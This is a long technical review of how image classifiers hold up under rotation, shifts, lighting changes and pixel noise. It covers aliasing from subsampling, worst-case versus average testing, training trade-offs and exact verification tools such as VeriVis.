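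The team plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images to find out why. The plots have many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that only increases the loss stops at the nearest peak, where the loss is often too small to change the label. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but wide flat areas, where the search has no slope to follow.

The loss also has many local maxima when searching over pixel noise, but earlier experiments found that these maxima have similar values, so it matters little which one the search reaches. A search over thousands of pixel values also has many more directions for getting around a region of lower loss than a search over one angle and two shifts.

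For 50 random ImageNet pictures, Engstrom and colleagues marked every tested angle at which the classifier was wrong. The classifier could be wrong at one angle, right at a larger one and wrong again at a still larger one. Correct answers at 10 and 20 degrees therefore do not guarantee a correct answer at 15. Averages over a class, like those of Bunne and colleagues, hide this unevenness.

Testing a network with gradient search alone would have overstated its worst-case accuracy by a factor of about two on ImageNet and more than twenty on CIFAR-10.

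### Cut corners and black borders

Rotating or shifting a picture moves part of it out of the frame and fills the empty space with padding. The classifier might then fail because part of the object is missing, which would be a flaw in the test.

Engstrom and colleagues tested whether lost content explains the low accuracy by placing each picture on a black canvas large enough to keep all of it in view, and training new networks on these pictures. Worst-case accuracy was still very low, at 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content is not the main cause.

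The canvas test does not rule out the padding itself as a cause of errors. In another test, the team filled the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Networks trained with one kind of padding and tested with the other lost a significant amount of accuracy. Some errors in any rotation test may therefore come from a kind of border that was missing from the training images. Results obtained with black padding also may not apply to camera images, where more of the scene fills those gaps.

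### One pixel is enough

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested four one-pixel changes, all too small for people to notice, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In the first, they cut a square out of the picture, scaled it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the picture to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The third replaced the black with a smooth continuation of the picture, and the fourth enlarged the small picture by one pixel instead of moving it.

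Three networks from the PyTorch library changed their label for 6% to 7% of the moved squares and for 18% to 20% of the small pictures on black. A version of ResNet-50 from the Keras library changed its label for 14% and 29%, respectively. Azulay and Weiss applied the same change to every picture without searching for harmful shifts, so these are rates for an arbitrary shift, not the worst case.

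The results were surprising because convolutional networks seem designed to ignore position. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records how well the pixels match it at each place, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the pattern in the map moves one place to the right and otherwise stays the same. Many networks end by averaging each map over all positions, which gives the same result wherever the pattern lies. A network made only of these steps would give the same scores wherever the object was, unless it reached the edge of the image.

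Most networks also shrink their maps along the way to save computation, usually by keeping every second value in each direction. This is called subsampling, and it makes the result depend on position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with the row

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, takes the larger value of each successive pair and gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves one place to the left and its first value reappears at the end, it becomes

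0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0,

and max-pooling gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The average has doubled from 0.5 to 1, although the pattern only moved by one place.

After one round of subsampling, the output is certain to stay the same only for shifts by a multiple of two pixels. Each further round doubles that number, so after five rounds the shift must be a multiple of 32. Zhang observed this doubling inside VGG, an older convolutional network. Azulay and Weiss calculate that InceptionResNetV2, which shrinks its feature maps by a factor of 60 in each direction, is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

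Discarding values from a signal is safe only if the remaining sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. At lower rates, fine detail appears as false coarse detail, an effect called aliasing. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards.

The textbook remedy is to blur before subsampling. In Zhang's example, taking the larger value in every neighbouring pair, including overlapping pairs, gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. This row is then blurred with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and every second value is kept. The result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original position and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The two results still differ, but both now average 0.75.

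To test whether subsampling causes this sensitivity to shifts, Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached an accuracy of about 80%, but the one without subsampling never changed its answer when the picture moved. This is strong evidence that subsampling is the cause, but removing it is impractical for large photographs because keeping every feature map at full size takes too much computation.

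Blurring adds little computation but is less effective. When Zhang added it to ResNet-50, the share of ImageNet pictures that received the same label at two random positions rose by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the strength of the blur. Azulay and Weiss found that after a one-pixel shift, networks with this blur still changed their label for about 15% of small pictures on a black background.

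They trace the remaining sensitivity to the thresholds that networks apply between layers. For example, blurring a row of zeros containing a single 1 with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, then keeping every second value, gives either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on where the 1 was. Both rows add up to 8, so the blur has removed the total's dependence on position. But if the next step lets through only values above 5, it removes everything in the first row and keeps the 6 in the second, which makes the total depend on position again.

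### The subject is usually in the middle

A network could in principle learn to ignore position despite subsampling. Standard training uses randomly placed crops of each picture, so the same object appears in many positions. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy under the worst shift was 60% with these crops and 45% without them.

Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches a network to ignore movement only for pictures that resemble its training pictures. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. When the researchers marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that nearly all were centred close-ups of the face. A network can classify such pictures perfectly without learning to recognise a distant terrier in a corner.

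Two experiments support this. When the small picture on the black background measured about 220 pixels, close to the input size of most of the networks, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks. Azulay and Weiss also used a network's internal responses to measure how similar ordinary test pictures were to their ten nearest training pictures. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical pictures, those most similar to the training pictures, and approached 30% for the least typical, even though the shifts were of the kind used in training.

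The second experiment is more convincing because it uses no black border or unusual resizing. Its result also means that an average over ImageNet understates the problem for objects that are far away or surrounded by others.

### Newer networks under shifts of a few pixels

The networks in these studies date from 2012 to 2017. Shifman and Weiss repeated the shift test on newer networks, using a method that needs no padding or interpolation. They scaled each ImageNet picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped a 224 by 224 window, and moved the window by whole pixels. Each shift removes a strip of the scene on one side and adds a new strip on the other, much as turning a camera slightly does. They used 1,000 pictures in which the object stays fully visible in every window.

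The table shows the share of pictures whose predicted label changed. ConvNeXt, listed in its small and large versions, is a modern convolutional network. DINOv2 and OpenCLIP are based on vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and process them together. DINOv2 was trained on a large collection of pictures without labels, and OpenCLIP on two billion pictures paired with text. The last row shows a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing.

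| | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 3.9% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| Alias-free network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

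For ordinary photographs, Azulay and Weiss had earlier measured a rate of 6.1% for the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 with moving squares, close to the 5.5% here. The rate is less than half that for the best newer networks, but there is still a gap between random and worst-case shifts. For DINOv2, the worst shift of nine pixels changes the label nearly four times as often as a random one.

Large training sets do not guarantee stability. OpenCLIP was no more stable than ResNet-50, and the large ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet alone, was slightly more stable than DINOv2. The comparison with DINOv2 is not quite fair to OpenCLIP, because Shifman and Weiss assigned OpenCLIP's labels by looking up similar labelled pictures, while DINOv2 had a trained final layer. This may explain part of the difference between the two models.

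The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure: a one-pixel shift significantly changes the result for about 40% of test images. This figure comes from a search for the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and it counts how often the worst one-pixel shift changes the match, not the label. Many of those pictures may be almost equally similar to the test image, so a tiny change in the network's internal description can change which one is matched. That matters for image search and for systems that build on the description, but keeping the same match is a much stricter test than keeping the same label.

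Vision transformers have a similar subsampling problem. Their patches do not overlap, so a small shift moves some of an object's pixels from one patch to the next. When Shifman and Weiss slid the window across a picture of a black widow spider, DINOv2's probability for the correct class rose and fell at regular intervals. They attribute this pattern to the patches.

Aliasing causes only some of these label changes. The alias-free network gives exactly the same output when a picture shifts by whole pixels and the strip pushed off one side reappears on the other. It still changes its label when the strip is instead filled with a new part of the scene. Those errors must come from the new content at the edge, which blurring inside the network cannot remove.

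These tests covered only whole-pixel shifts, so they do not replace the 31% that Engstrom and colleagues measured on ImageNet using larger shifts combined with rotation.

### Brightness and contrast

Researchers test lighting changes separately, by applying fixed amounts of corruption to pictures and measuring average accuracy. The best-known test is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It corrupts ImageNet's validation pictures in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast, each at five levels of severity. The networks must not have trained on these pictures.

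The benchmark adds up a network's errors over the five levels and divides the total by AlexNet's total (AlexNet is a network from 2012). A score of 57 means the network made 57% as many errors as AlexNet, not that its error rate was 57%. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 would score 55, because it gets 23.9% of them wrong and AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong.

| | Clean pictures | Brightness | Contrast | Gaussian noise |
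|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 63 | 68 | 80 | 89 |
| ResNet-50 | 55 | 57 | 71 | 80 |

ResNet-50 keeps nearly all its advantage over AlexNet when brightness changes, loses part of it when contrast changes and loses more under noise. Lighting changes therefore seem to have been among the milder problems, even for networks of that period. But the ratios give ResNet-50's errors only relative to AlexNet's at each level, so they do not show how far accuracy fell.

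Later evidence for CLIP, the type of model that OpenCLIP reproduces, supports the same conclusion. *SwordBench* (2026), a test for methods that alter a network's internal representation of a picture, tried 19 ImageNet-C corruptions on CLIP models. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise, the graininess caused by the discrete nature of light, lowered accuracy consistently across versions of the model, while brightness and contrast changes did not. This was a quick check to choose corruptions for a different experiment, not a full measurement of robustness to lighting. It also left out the highest severity level because the damage often hides the object, so a wrong label would not show a weakness in the classifier.

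Bunne and colleagues found signs of greater sensitivity. They trained a small additional network to find the strongest changes of colour and position that AlexNet could tolerate, and the colour changes it found were weak. However, the additional network could also mix the red, green and blue values, so its changes were not limited to brightness and contrast.

None of these tests includes a search for the worst lighting. A benchmark with five levels samples a few settings of α and β, as a grid samples a few angles. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that they measure average performance. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore does not establish local transformational robustness for any range of lighting, although the two should be easier to reconcile for lighting than for rotation, since a grid over two parameters takes little compute.

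### Rotation and shift together

A classifier can withstand rotation and shift separately on an image and still fail when the two are combined. Engstrom and colleagues tested large movements on MNIST. The worst shift alone caused errors on 10.2% of the digits and the worst rotation alone on 29.0%, so at most 39.2% failed either test. The combination caused errors on 74.0%, so at least 34.8% of the digits passed both separate tests but failed the combined one. The same calculation gives no such minimum for ImageNet, because the separate tests already caught most of the failures there.

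Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, examined the question for movements of less than a pixel. They point out that under bilinear interpolation, the effects of separate movements do not simply add up, however small the movements are. In a black row with one white pixel, for example, moving the row by 0.2 pixel in either direction lowers the value at the white pixel's original position from 1 to 0.8. If a rotation moves this part of the picture 0.2 pixel to the right and a shift moves it 0.2 pixel to the left, adding the two losses would give 0.6, but the movements cancel out and the value stays at 1.

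How such differences combine over all the pixels determines whether they affect the label. Bounja and Sakat looked for cases where they do, and found a CIFAR-10 picture with the following gaps between the scores of its original class and one rival class.

| | First shift | Second shift |
|---|---|---|
| First rotation | −0.25 | 0.21 |
| Second rotation | 0.20 | −0.34 |

If each rotation and each shift contributed a fixed amount, the two diagonals would have the same sum, but they sum to −0.59 and 0.41. Each rotation is harmless with one shift and harmful with the other, so rating rotations and shifts separately could not predict all four outcomes.

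The researchers tested a small ConvNeXt on 256 photographs, applying 64 combinations of rotation and shift to each photograph. The rotations and shifts were at most about 0.15 degrees and 0.4 pixel in each direction. The label changed in 3,064 of 16,384 cases (19%). This is not an estimate for photographs in general, because the researchers had chosen half of the photographs for their small margins.

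They then tried to predict these changes from the original pictures. Adding up the separate effects of rotation and shift was wrong in 11.97% of cases, and a formula that also includes their interaction was wrong in 10.23%. Running the network on a much smaller version of each combined movement and extrapolating was wrong in 10.00%. Always predicting that the label stays the same would have been wrong in 19%.

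At this scale, separate measurements predict most joint failures, and accounting for the interaction brings a modest gain. The gain came entirely from fewer false alarms, as the joint formula missed 688 of the 3,064 changes and the separate method missed 648. The joint formula was more useful for choosing a harmful combination. On 512 other CIFAR-10 pictures, the combinations it picked changed 51 labels, compared with 41 for those picked by adding separate effects.

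Brightness and contrast can interact in the same way, but only when pixel values are clipped. Otherwise, their effects on a pixel add up exactly. For example, if values are clipped at 1, raising the brightness of a white pixel by 0.1 changes nothing, and lowering the contrast factor to 0.9 reduces its value from 1 to 0.9. Doing both leaves the pixel at 1, even though the separate effects add up to a loss of 0.1.

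The elaborate formula was no better than the margin at finding the photographs most at risk. Among 64 photographs that Bounja and Sakat had not selected for small margins, these tiny movements changed the classifier's label for seven. Six of the seven were among the 13 photographs with the smallest margins, and six were among the 13 that the formula ranked as most vulnerable.

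## Does training against pixel noise protect against transformations, or the reverse?

Training against one kind of change gives almost no protection against the other. Networks trained against pixel noise still get most images wrong under the worst rotation and shift, and networks trained on rotated and shifted images still fail under noise. A network can learn to withstand both, but so far such networks have handled each kind of change less well than networks trained against it alone.

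### Noise-trained networks under rotation and shift

Engstrom and colleagues included two networks trained against pixel noise in their tests of large rotations and shifts, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They had none for ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images and worst-case accuracy under each kind of movement.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
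|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 98.7% | 92.6% | 80.2% |
| Shift only | 89.8% | 34.1% | 66.2% | 59.0% |
| Rotation only | 71.0% | 72.0% | 24.7% | 21.0% |
| Rotation and shift | 26.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, training against pixel noise made the network far more vulnerable to transformations, because it handled shifts worse. Under rotation alone, the noise-trained network did as well as the one trained without noise.

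On CIFAR-10, training against pixel noise made little difference to robustness against shifts or rotations. The noise-trained network starts from a lower accuracy, so a fairer comparison counts only the pictures that each network classifies correctly when they are unchanged. Under the worst shift, the noise-trained network still classifies 74% of these correctly, and the ordinary network 71%. For rotation, the shares are 26% and 27%. When rotation and shift are combined, the ranking depends on the padding. In a separate comparison with black padding, the noise-trained network scored 7.2% and the ordinary one 8.1%. With mirrored edges, the scores were 12.9% and 5.4%.

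Two later studies made the same comparison with other networks and nearly the same range of movements: Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) and Rowe, Thérien and colleagues' *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition* (2022). The next table shows worst-case accuracy under rotation and shift in all three studies.

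| | Ordinary | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues | 26.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MNIST, Rowe and colleagues | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, Rowe and colleagues | 25.9% | 15.5% to 18.5% |

Only the first study shows a large drop in accuracy on MNIST. In the other two, the ordinary network already failed on almost every digit, so noise training could hardly lower its accuracy further. The MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues averages its last feature maps over all positions, which tends to make it more tolerant of shifts and may explain why its ordinary version did better. On CIFAR-10, noise training helped slightly in two studies and hurt in the third. Every noise-trained network in the table classifies less than a fifth of the images correctly.

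Tramèr and Boneh also found that the first layer of a noise-trained MNIST network largely suppresses pixel values below 0.3 and has a second threshold at 0.7. This nearly rounds each pixel to black or white, as in the earlier example. Such rounding may even do harm when the image moves, because shifting a sharp edge by half a pixel produces greys near 0.5. Noise of up to 0.3 on a black-and-white digit never produces these greys. The grid of Engstrom and colleagues includes shifts of 1.5 pixels, which do produce them. Neither team tested this explanation.

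Training on rotations and shifts did not protect against pixel noise in Tramèr and Boneh's tests. Their MNIST network trained this way had 94.6% accuracy under the worst rotations and shifts, but 0% under pixel noise of up to 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network also had 0% accuracy under noise, at a limit of only 4/255. Ordinary networks score 0% at these limits too, so the tests don't show whether the training makes networks more vulnerable to noise.

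### One strong pixel among many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple artificial task no classifier can do well against both kinds of change. Each "image" has a label of +1 or −1, one strong pixel and d weak ones. The strong pixel has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1/α. Each weak pixel has a mean of η times the label, where η = α/√d, and a standard deviation of 1. Pixel values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

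With α = 2 and d = 200, a weak pixel averages 0.14 in the direction of the label and has the right sign only 56% of the time. But the sum of all 200 weak pixels has the right sign about 98% of the time, as does the strong pixel alone, so a classifier can rely on either the sum or the strong pixel.

The noise limit is ε = 2η, or 0.28 here. Such noise can move the average of every weak pixel from 0.14 to −0.14, so their sum points to the wrong label. The strong pixel's average falls only from 1 to 0.72, and a classifier that uses only this pixel still has an accuracy of at least 92%.

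Movement has the opposite effect. Tramèr and Boneh model a small rotation or shift as a swap that moves the strong pixel to one of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49. A classifier that reads the strong pixel's old position then gets a weak pixel instead, and an attacker with 48 weak pixels to choose from can nearly always find one with the wrong sign. A classifier that ignores all 49 positions and adds up the remaining pixels is unaffected by the swap and stays at least 95% accurate, but noise reverses those pixels and cuts its accuracy to about 4%.

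The theorem covers every possible classifier, including any compromise between these two. It states that the error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least

1/2 − O(1/√N),

where the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the range of movement grows. Always answering +1 gives an error rate of exactly 1/2. For the numbers above, Tramèr and Boneh estimate a minimum of about 42.5%.

The proof shows that the two attacks can make images with opposite labels look alike. Noise on an image labelled −1 leaves the strong pixel pointing to −1 but shifts the weak ones towards +1. In an image labelled +1, the weak pixels already point to +1, and an attacker who can choose which of N values to put in the strong pixel's place can make it look like a strong pixel pointing to −1. The two altered images follow almost the same distribution, so a classifier that gains accuracy against one attack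 loses as much against the other.

The proof depends on three assumptions, none of which fits real images well. First, the noise must be large enough to reverse every weak pixel. If it is less than half the stated limit, the weak pixels still indicate the correct class on average. Second, the weak pixels must be independent and interchangeable, whereas a real rotation moves each pixel's neighbours along with it. Third, the strong pixel must be hard to recognise once it has moved. If its value were 10 or −10 instead of about 1, a classifier could find it anywhere by looking for the most extreme value, and neither noise of 0.28 nor a swap would matter. A digit's stroke or a dog's eye is more like this easily found pixel than the one in the theorem.

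Tramèr and Boneh say that such distributions are much simpler than real data and need not show that failures are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak pixels. If so, the theorem would describe how networks go wrong without setting a limit on what they can do.

### Wider rotations, larger noise

In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues trained networks on random rotations within a range that grew step by step to 180 degrees either way, and measured how often noise changed the label. As the range widened, the networks withstood less noise. With the widest range on CIFAR-10, noise of 2/255 reduced the share of unchanged labels by more than 50%. They also trained networks against noise with a growing limit ε, and as ε rose, random rotations and shifts changed a larger share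 of labels. Both trends held on several datasets, including for networks with built-in tolerance to rotation.

These measurements use random movements, so they describe average behaviour, not worst-case accuracy. The first trend also describes networks that were not trained against noise, which have little robustness to lose. Results for one type of network on CIFAR-10 show how the training methods compare.

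| Training | No change | Noise up to 8/255 | Random rotation up to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.1% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0.0% | 83.8% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Noise, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Random rotations, then noise | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| Noise added to rotated pictures | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Random rotations, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

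Training on noise and rotation in separate stages fails because the second stage erases the robustness gained in the first. Adding noise to rotated pictures from the start preserves some robustness to both, but accuracy on unchanged pictures falls to 54.6%, compared with 80.1% after noise training alone. Gradually raising the range of angles and the noise limit during training recovers part of this loss. The test includes upside-down pictures, which cameras seldom produce, so these figures may overstate how much accuracy is lost when a classifier only has to tolerate rotations of 10 degrees.

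Researchers often call a noise-trained network a "PGD" network, after projected gradient descent, the usual method of searching for harmful noise. Two networks in the table fit that name, but under random rotation the one trained on upright pictures is 33% accurate and the one trained on rotated pictures is 54% accurate. When a paper on certification compares a "PGD" network with others, the comparison is therefore evidence about noise training only if the paper states that the PGD network's training images were not also rotated or shifted.

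Kamath and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem of their own, again for one strong feature and many weak ones. Here the strong feature sits at the centre of rotation and never moves. It matches the label with probability p. The weak features follow a fixed pattern that a rotation scrambles, and the supplement to *Can we have it all?* allows noise of up to 4/√d, enough to reverse them. If a classifier's accuracy under noise is at least 1 − e, its accuracy under random rotation is at most

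e · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.9, for example, a classifier that is 95% accurate under noise can be at most 45% accurate under rotation. But a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate under both, because neither attack can change that feature. The theorem rules out accuracy above p under both attacks, but if p is high, a classifier can still be very robust to both.

### Training against both at once

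Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training one network against both noise and movement. For each training image, they searched for the most harmful noise and, separately, for the most harmful of ten random movements. They then trained the network either on both altered images or only on the more harmful one.

Training on the worse one gave the following accuracies on 1,000 MNIST digits, next to those of specialised networks trained against a single attack.

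| | Noise | Rotation and shift | Either, whichever is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised networks | 91.4% | 94.6% | at best 91.4% |
| Jointly trained network | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

The upper right figure is the most that one network could reach if it matched both specialists and failed on the same digits under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a noise limit of 4/255, the corresponding maximum was 71.0%, and the jointly trained network reached 65.7%. Joint training therefore falls short of the maximum, but by far less than the theorem would suggest. The noise-trained network scored 8.7% on this combined measure, and the one trained on movement scored zero.

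Another experiment suggests that the two aims can even support each other. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, trained networks on noise patterns designed to keep fooling the network when the image rotates or shifts. This improved robustness by 2.5% on MNIST, 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Simply transforming ordinary attack patterns had no effect. The gains are small and do not show that the networks tolerated movement any better.

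### Noise on top of a rotation

A real image can be both noisy and rotated or shifted, for instance when a tilted camera takes a grainy picture. Engstrom and colleagues added the most harmful noise they could find to rotated and shifted images, and the losses in accuracy roughly added up. If noise alone lowers a network's accuracy by 20 points and movement alone lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. The researchers call the two kinds of robustness orthogonal because training against noise didn't help against movement, and because each attack lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without the other. The term fits their CIFAR-10 results better than their MNIST results, where training against noise clearly made networks more vulnerable to movement.

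Tramèr and Boneh tested an attack that divides a fixed limit between noise and movement, for example by using half the maximum noise and half the maximum movement. This mixture did more damage than an attack that chooses between full noise and full movement. On MNIST, jointly trained networks were 83.8% accurate against the either-or attack and 62.6% accurate against the mixture. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 65.7% and 56.0%. A small movement often does most of the harm, so the attacker can use the rest of the limit for noise.

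Rowe and colleagues object that an attacker need not split one budget between noise and movement, and they allow full noise on top of full movement. They prove that no linear classifier can do better than guessing against this attack, in a task much like that of Tramèr and Boneh. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Noise reverses the weak pixels, so the classifier has to rely on the strong one, which may be in any of N positions. It must weight all N positions equally, or the attacker will move the strong pixel to the position with the least weight. But then the classifier also adds up the reversed weak pixels in the other positions.

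The theorem sets N to an eighth of the number of pixels, which is 98 positions in a 784-pixel image. With a weak-pixel average of 1/28, the smallest the theorem allows, the strong pixel contributes at most 1 to the sum, while the other 97 contribute about −3.5 on average. The sum therefore gives the wrong label more often than not.

This result depends on the classifier being linear, even more than the earlier result depends on its artificial data. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network might search for the strong pixel, which a linear classifier cannot do. They then trained deep networks with TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) developed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* to balance accuracy on clean images against robustness. TRADES penalises wrong answers on clean images and adds a second penalty for the largest change in output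 that the permitted attack can cause. A factor sets the weight of this second penalty.

Rowe and colleagues tried different attacks in the second penalty. In one variant, TRADES-All, each training image receives noise, a movement or both, chosen at random. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with the robustness penalty at its highest weight, for noise of up to 0.031 and the same rotations and shifts as before.

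| Attack used in training | No change | Noise | Rotation and shift | Noise on top of rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% |
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The worse of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% |
| Noise on top of movement, always | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 19.4% |
| TRADES-All | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% |

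TRADES-All scores 3.5 points lower against noise and 6 points lower against movement than the networks specialised for each, but far higher than either under the combined attack. It even beats the network trained only on combined attacks. Training it took about 30 hours, compared with about 35 for noise training alone, because finding a harmful movement takes less computation than finding harmful noise.

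Here, noise and movement together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. For the network trained on the worse of the two attacks, noise lowers accuracy by 34 points and movement by 7. Adding those losses would leave accuracy at about 43%, but the measured figure is 14%. A network can therefore look robust to noise and to movement in separate tests and still fail on most pictures that contain both. Even the accuracies measured under the combined attack may be too high, because the attack picks the most harmful movement before adding noise, and another movement might have done more damage together with the noise.

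### Is the conflict inherent?

Ignoring an object's position can make a linear classifier more vulnerable to pixel noise. Suppose one class consists of black images with a single white pixel, anywhere among 784, and the other class is the all-black image. A linear classifier that ignores position has to give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the total brightness, which is 1 for the first class and 0 for the second. Adding just 0.00064 to every pixel of the black image raises its total about halfway to 1. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in general, the margin of a shift-invariant linear classifier can depend only on the average of the signal. The paper also shows that some neural networks behave like linear classifiers in simple cases.

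On the same task, a classifier that checks whether the brightest pixel exceeds 0.5 gives the right answer wherever the white pixel lies and under any noise below 0.5. Robustness to noise is therefore compatible in principle with robustness to whole-pixel shifts, and a proof that they conflict must depend on special features of the data or the classifier.

In the artificial data used in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, noise and movement can make images with opposite labels almost indistinguishable. The CIFAR-10 experiments do not show that the same is true of photographs.

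Two observations by Tramèr and Boneh suggest that training causes much of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Their jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, so the shortfall appeared only on new ones. They also describe a simple rule that would match the specialised networks on average over the two attacks. The rule sends pictures with the black borders left by rotation to the network trained on movement, and all others to the network trained on noise. Joint training did not produce a network that performed as well, even though this simple rule would have.

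That rule would be useless for a real camera, whose pictures have no black borders, and it does not defend against noise and movement together. It is not yet known whether better training can close the gap without the rule. The jointly trained networks tested against both worst-case noise and worst-case movement classified only small images, namely digits and 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Under the combined attack, the best of them correctly classified about a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

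## Can every shift, scale and brightness in a range be checked exactly?

Exact checking is possible in two cases. In the first, the transformation can produce only finitely many different images, as with whole-pixel shifts and rotations under the nearest-pixel rule, so a program can run the classifier on all of them. In the second, every pixel value is a linear function of the parameters, as with brightness and contrast, so a solver can search all settings at once and either find one that changes the label or prove that none does. Rotation with bilinear interpolation fits neither case and needs the bounding methods in the next section.

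### Turning a range of angles into a list

*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces VeriVis, a tool that lists every distinct image a transformation can produce. For example, as a picture rotates, a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves along a circle, and its rounded position changes only when it crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels. Between 0 and 2 degrees this happens three times, at about 0.29, 0.86 and 1.43 degrees. VeriVis collects these angles for all pixels and sorts them. The image stays the same between one angle on the list and the next, so testing one angle per interval covers the whole range.

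Rounding also means that lighting changes can produce only finitely many different pictures. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 3.2 to every pixel gives the same picture as adding 3. Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel value by a factor, and two factors give the same picture if their products round to the same values. At most 256 × 256 factors are needed to cover every possible result.

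The table shows the number of settings for a 224-by-224-pixel picture and the average time per picture on VGG-19 with a laptop's graphics card.

| Transformation | Range | Settings | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 steps out of 255 | 200 | 5 |
| Shift | −10 to 10 pixels each way | 400 | 9 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225 |
| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 715 |
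| Scaling | factor 0.99 to 1.01 each way | 244,036 | 1,799 |
| Shearing | −0.01 to 0.01 each way | 250,000 | 1,864 |

The first two counts look slightly too low. There are 201 whole numbers from −100 to 100, and 21 × 21 gives 441 shifts, so the program may have skipped one end of each range.

VeriVis needs only the classifier's answers, so it works even on commercial services that keep their networks secret. A larger network makes each run slower but does not lengthen the list. Checking a commercial service can still be prohibitively expensive. At the prices and response times that Pei and colleagues report, checking one picture for rotation on Google's service would have cost about $95 and taken 24 hours. They tested these services only on transformations with shorter lists.

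The guarantee for rotation holds only under the nearest-pixel rule. If a program interpolates and then rounds the result to 256 levels, the number of distinct pictures is still finite but much larger, because each pixel can take many shades of grey between one value and the next.

Combining transformations multiplies the lengths of their lists of pictures. Rotation with brightness gives 95,496 × 200, or about 19 million pictures, which would take VGG-19 about 31 hours at the measured 5.9 milliseconds per picture. The combined list is exact only if the program rounds pixel values after each transformation. Suppose a contrast change turns a pixel into 10.4 and a brightness change then adds 0.3. Rounding only at the end gives 11, but rounding after each change gives 10.

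### Fifteen vision systems

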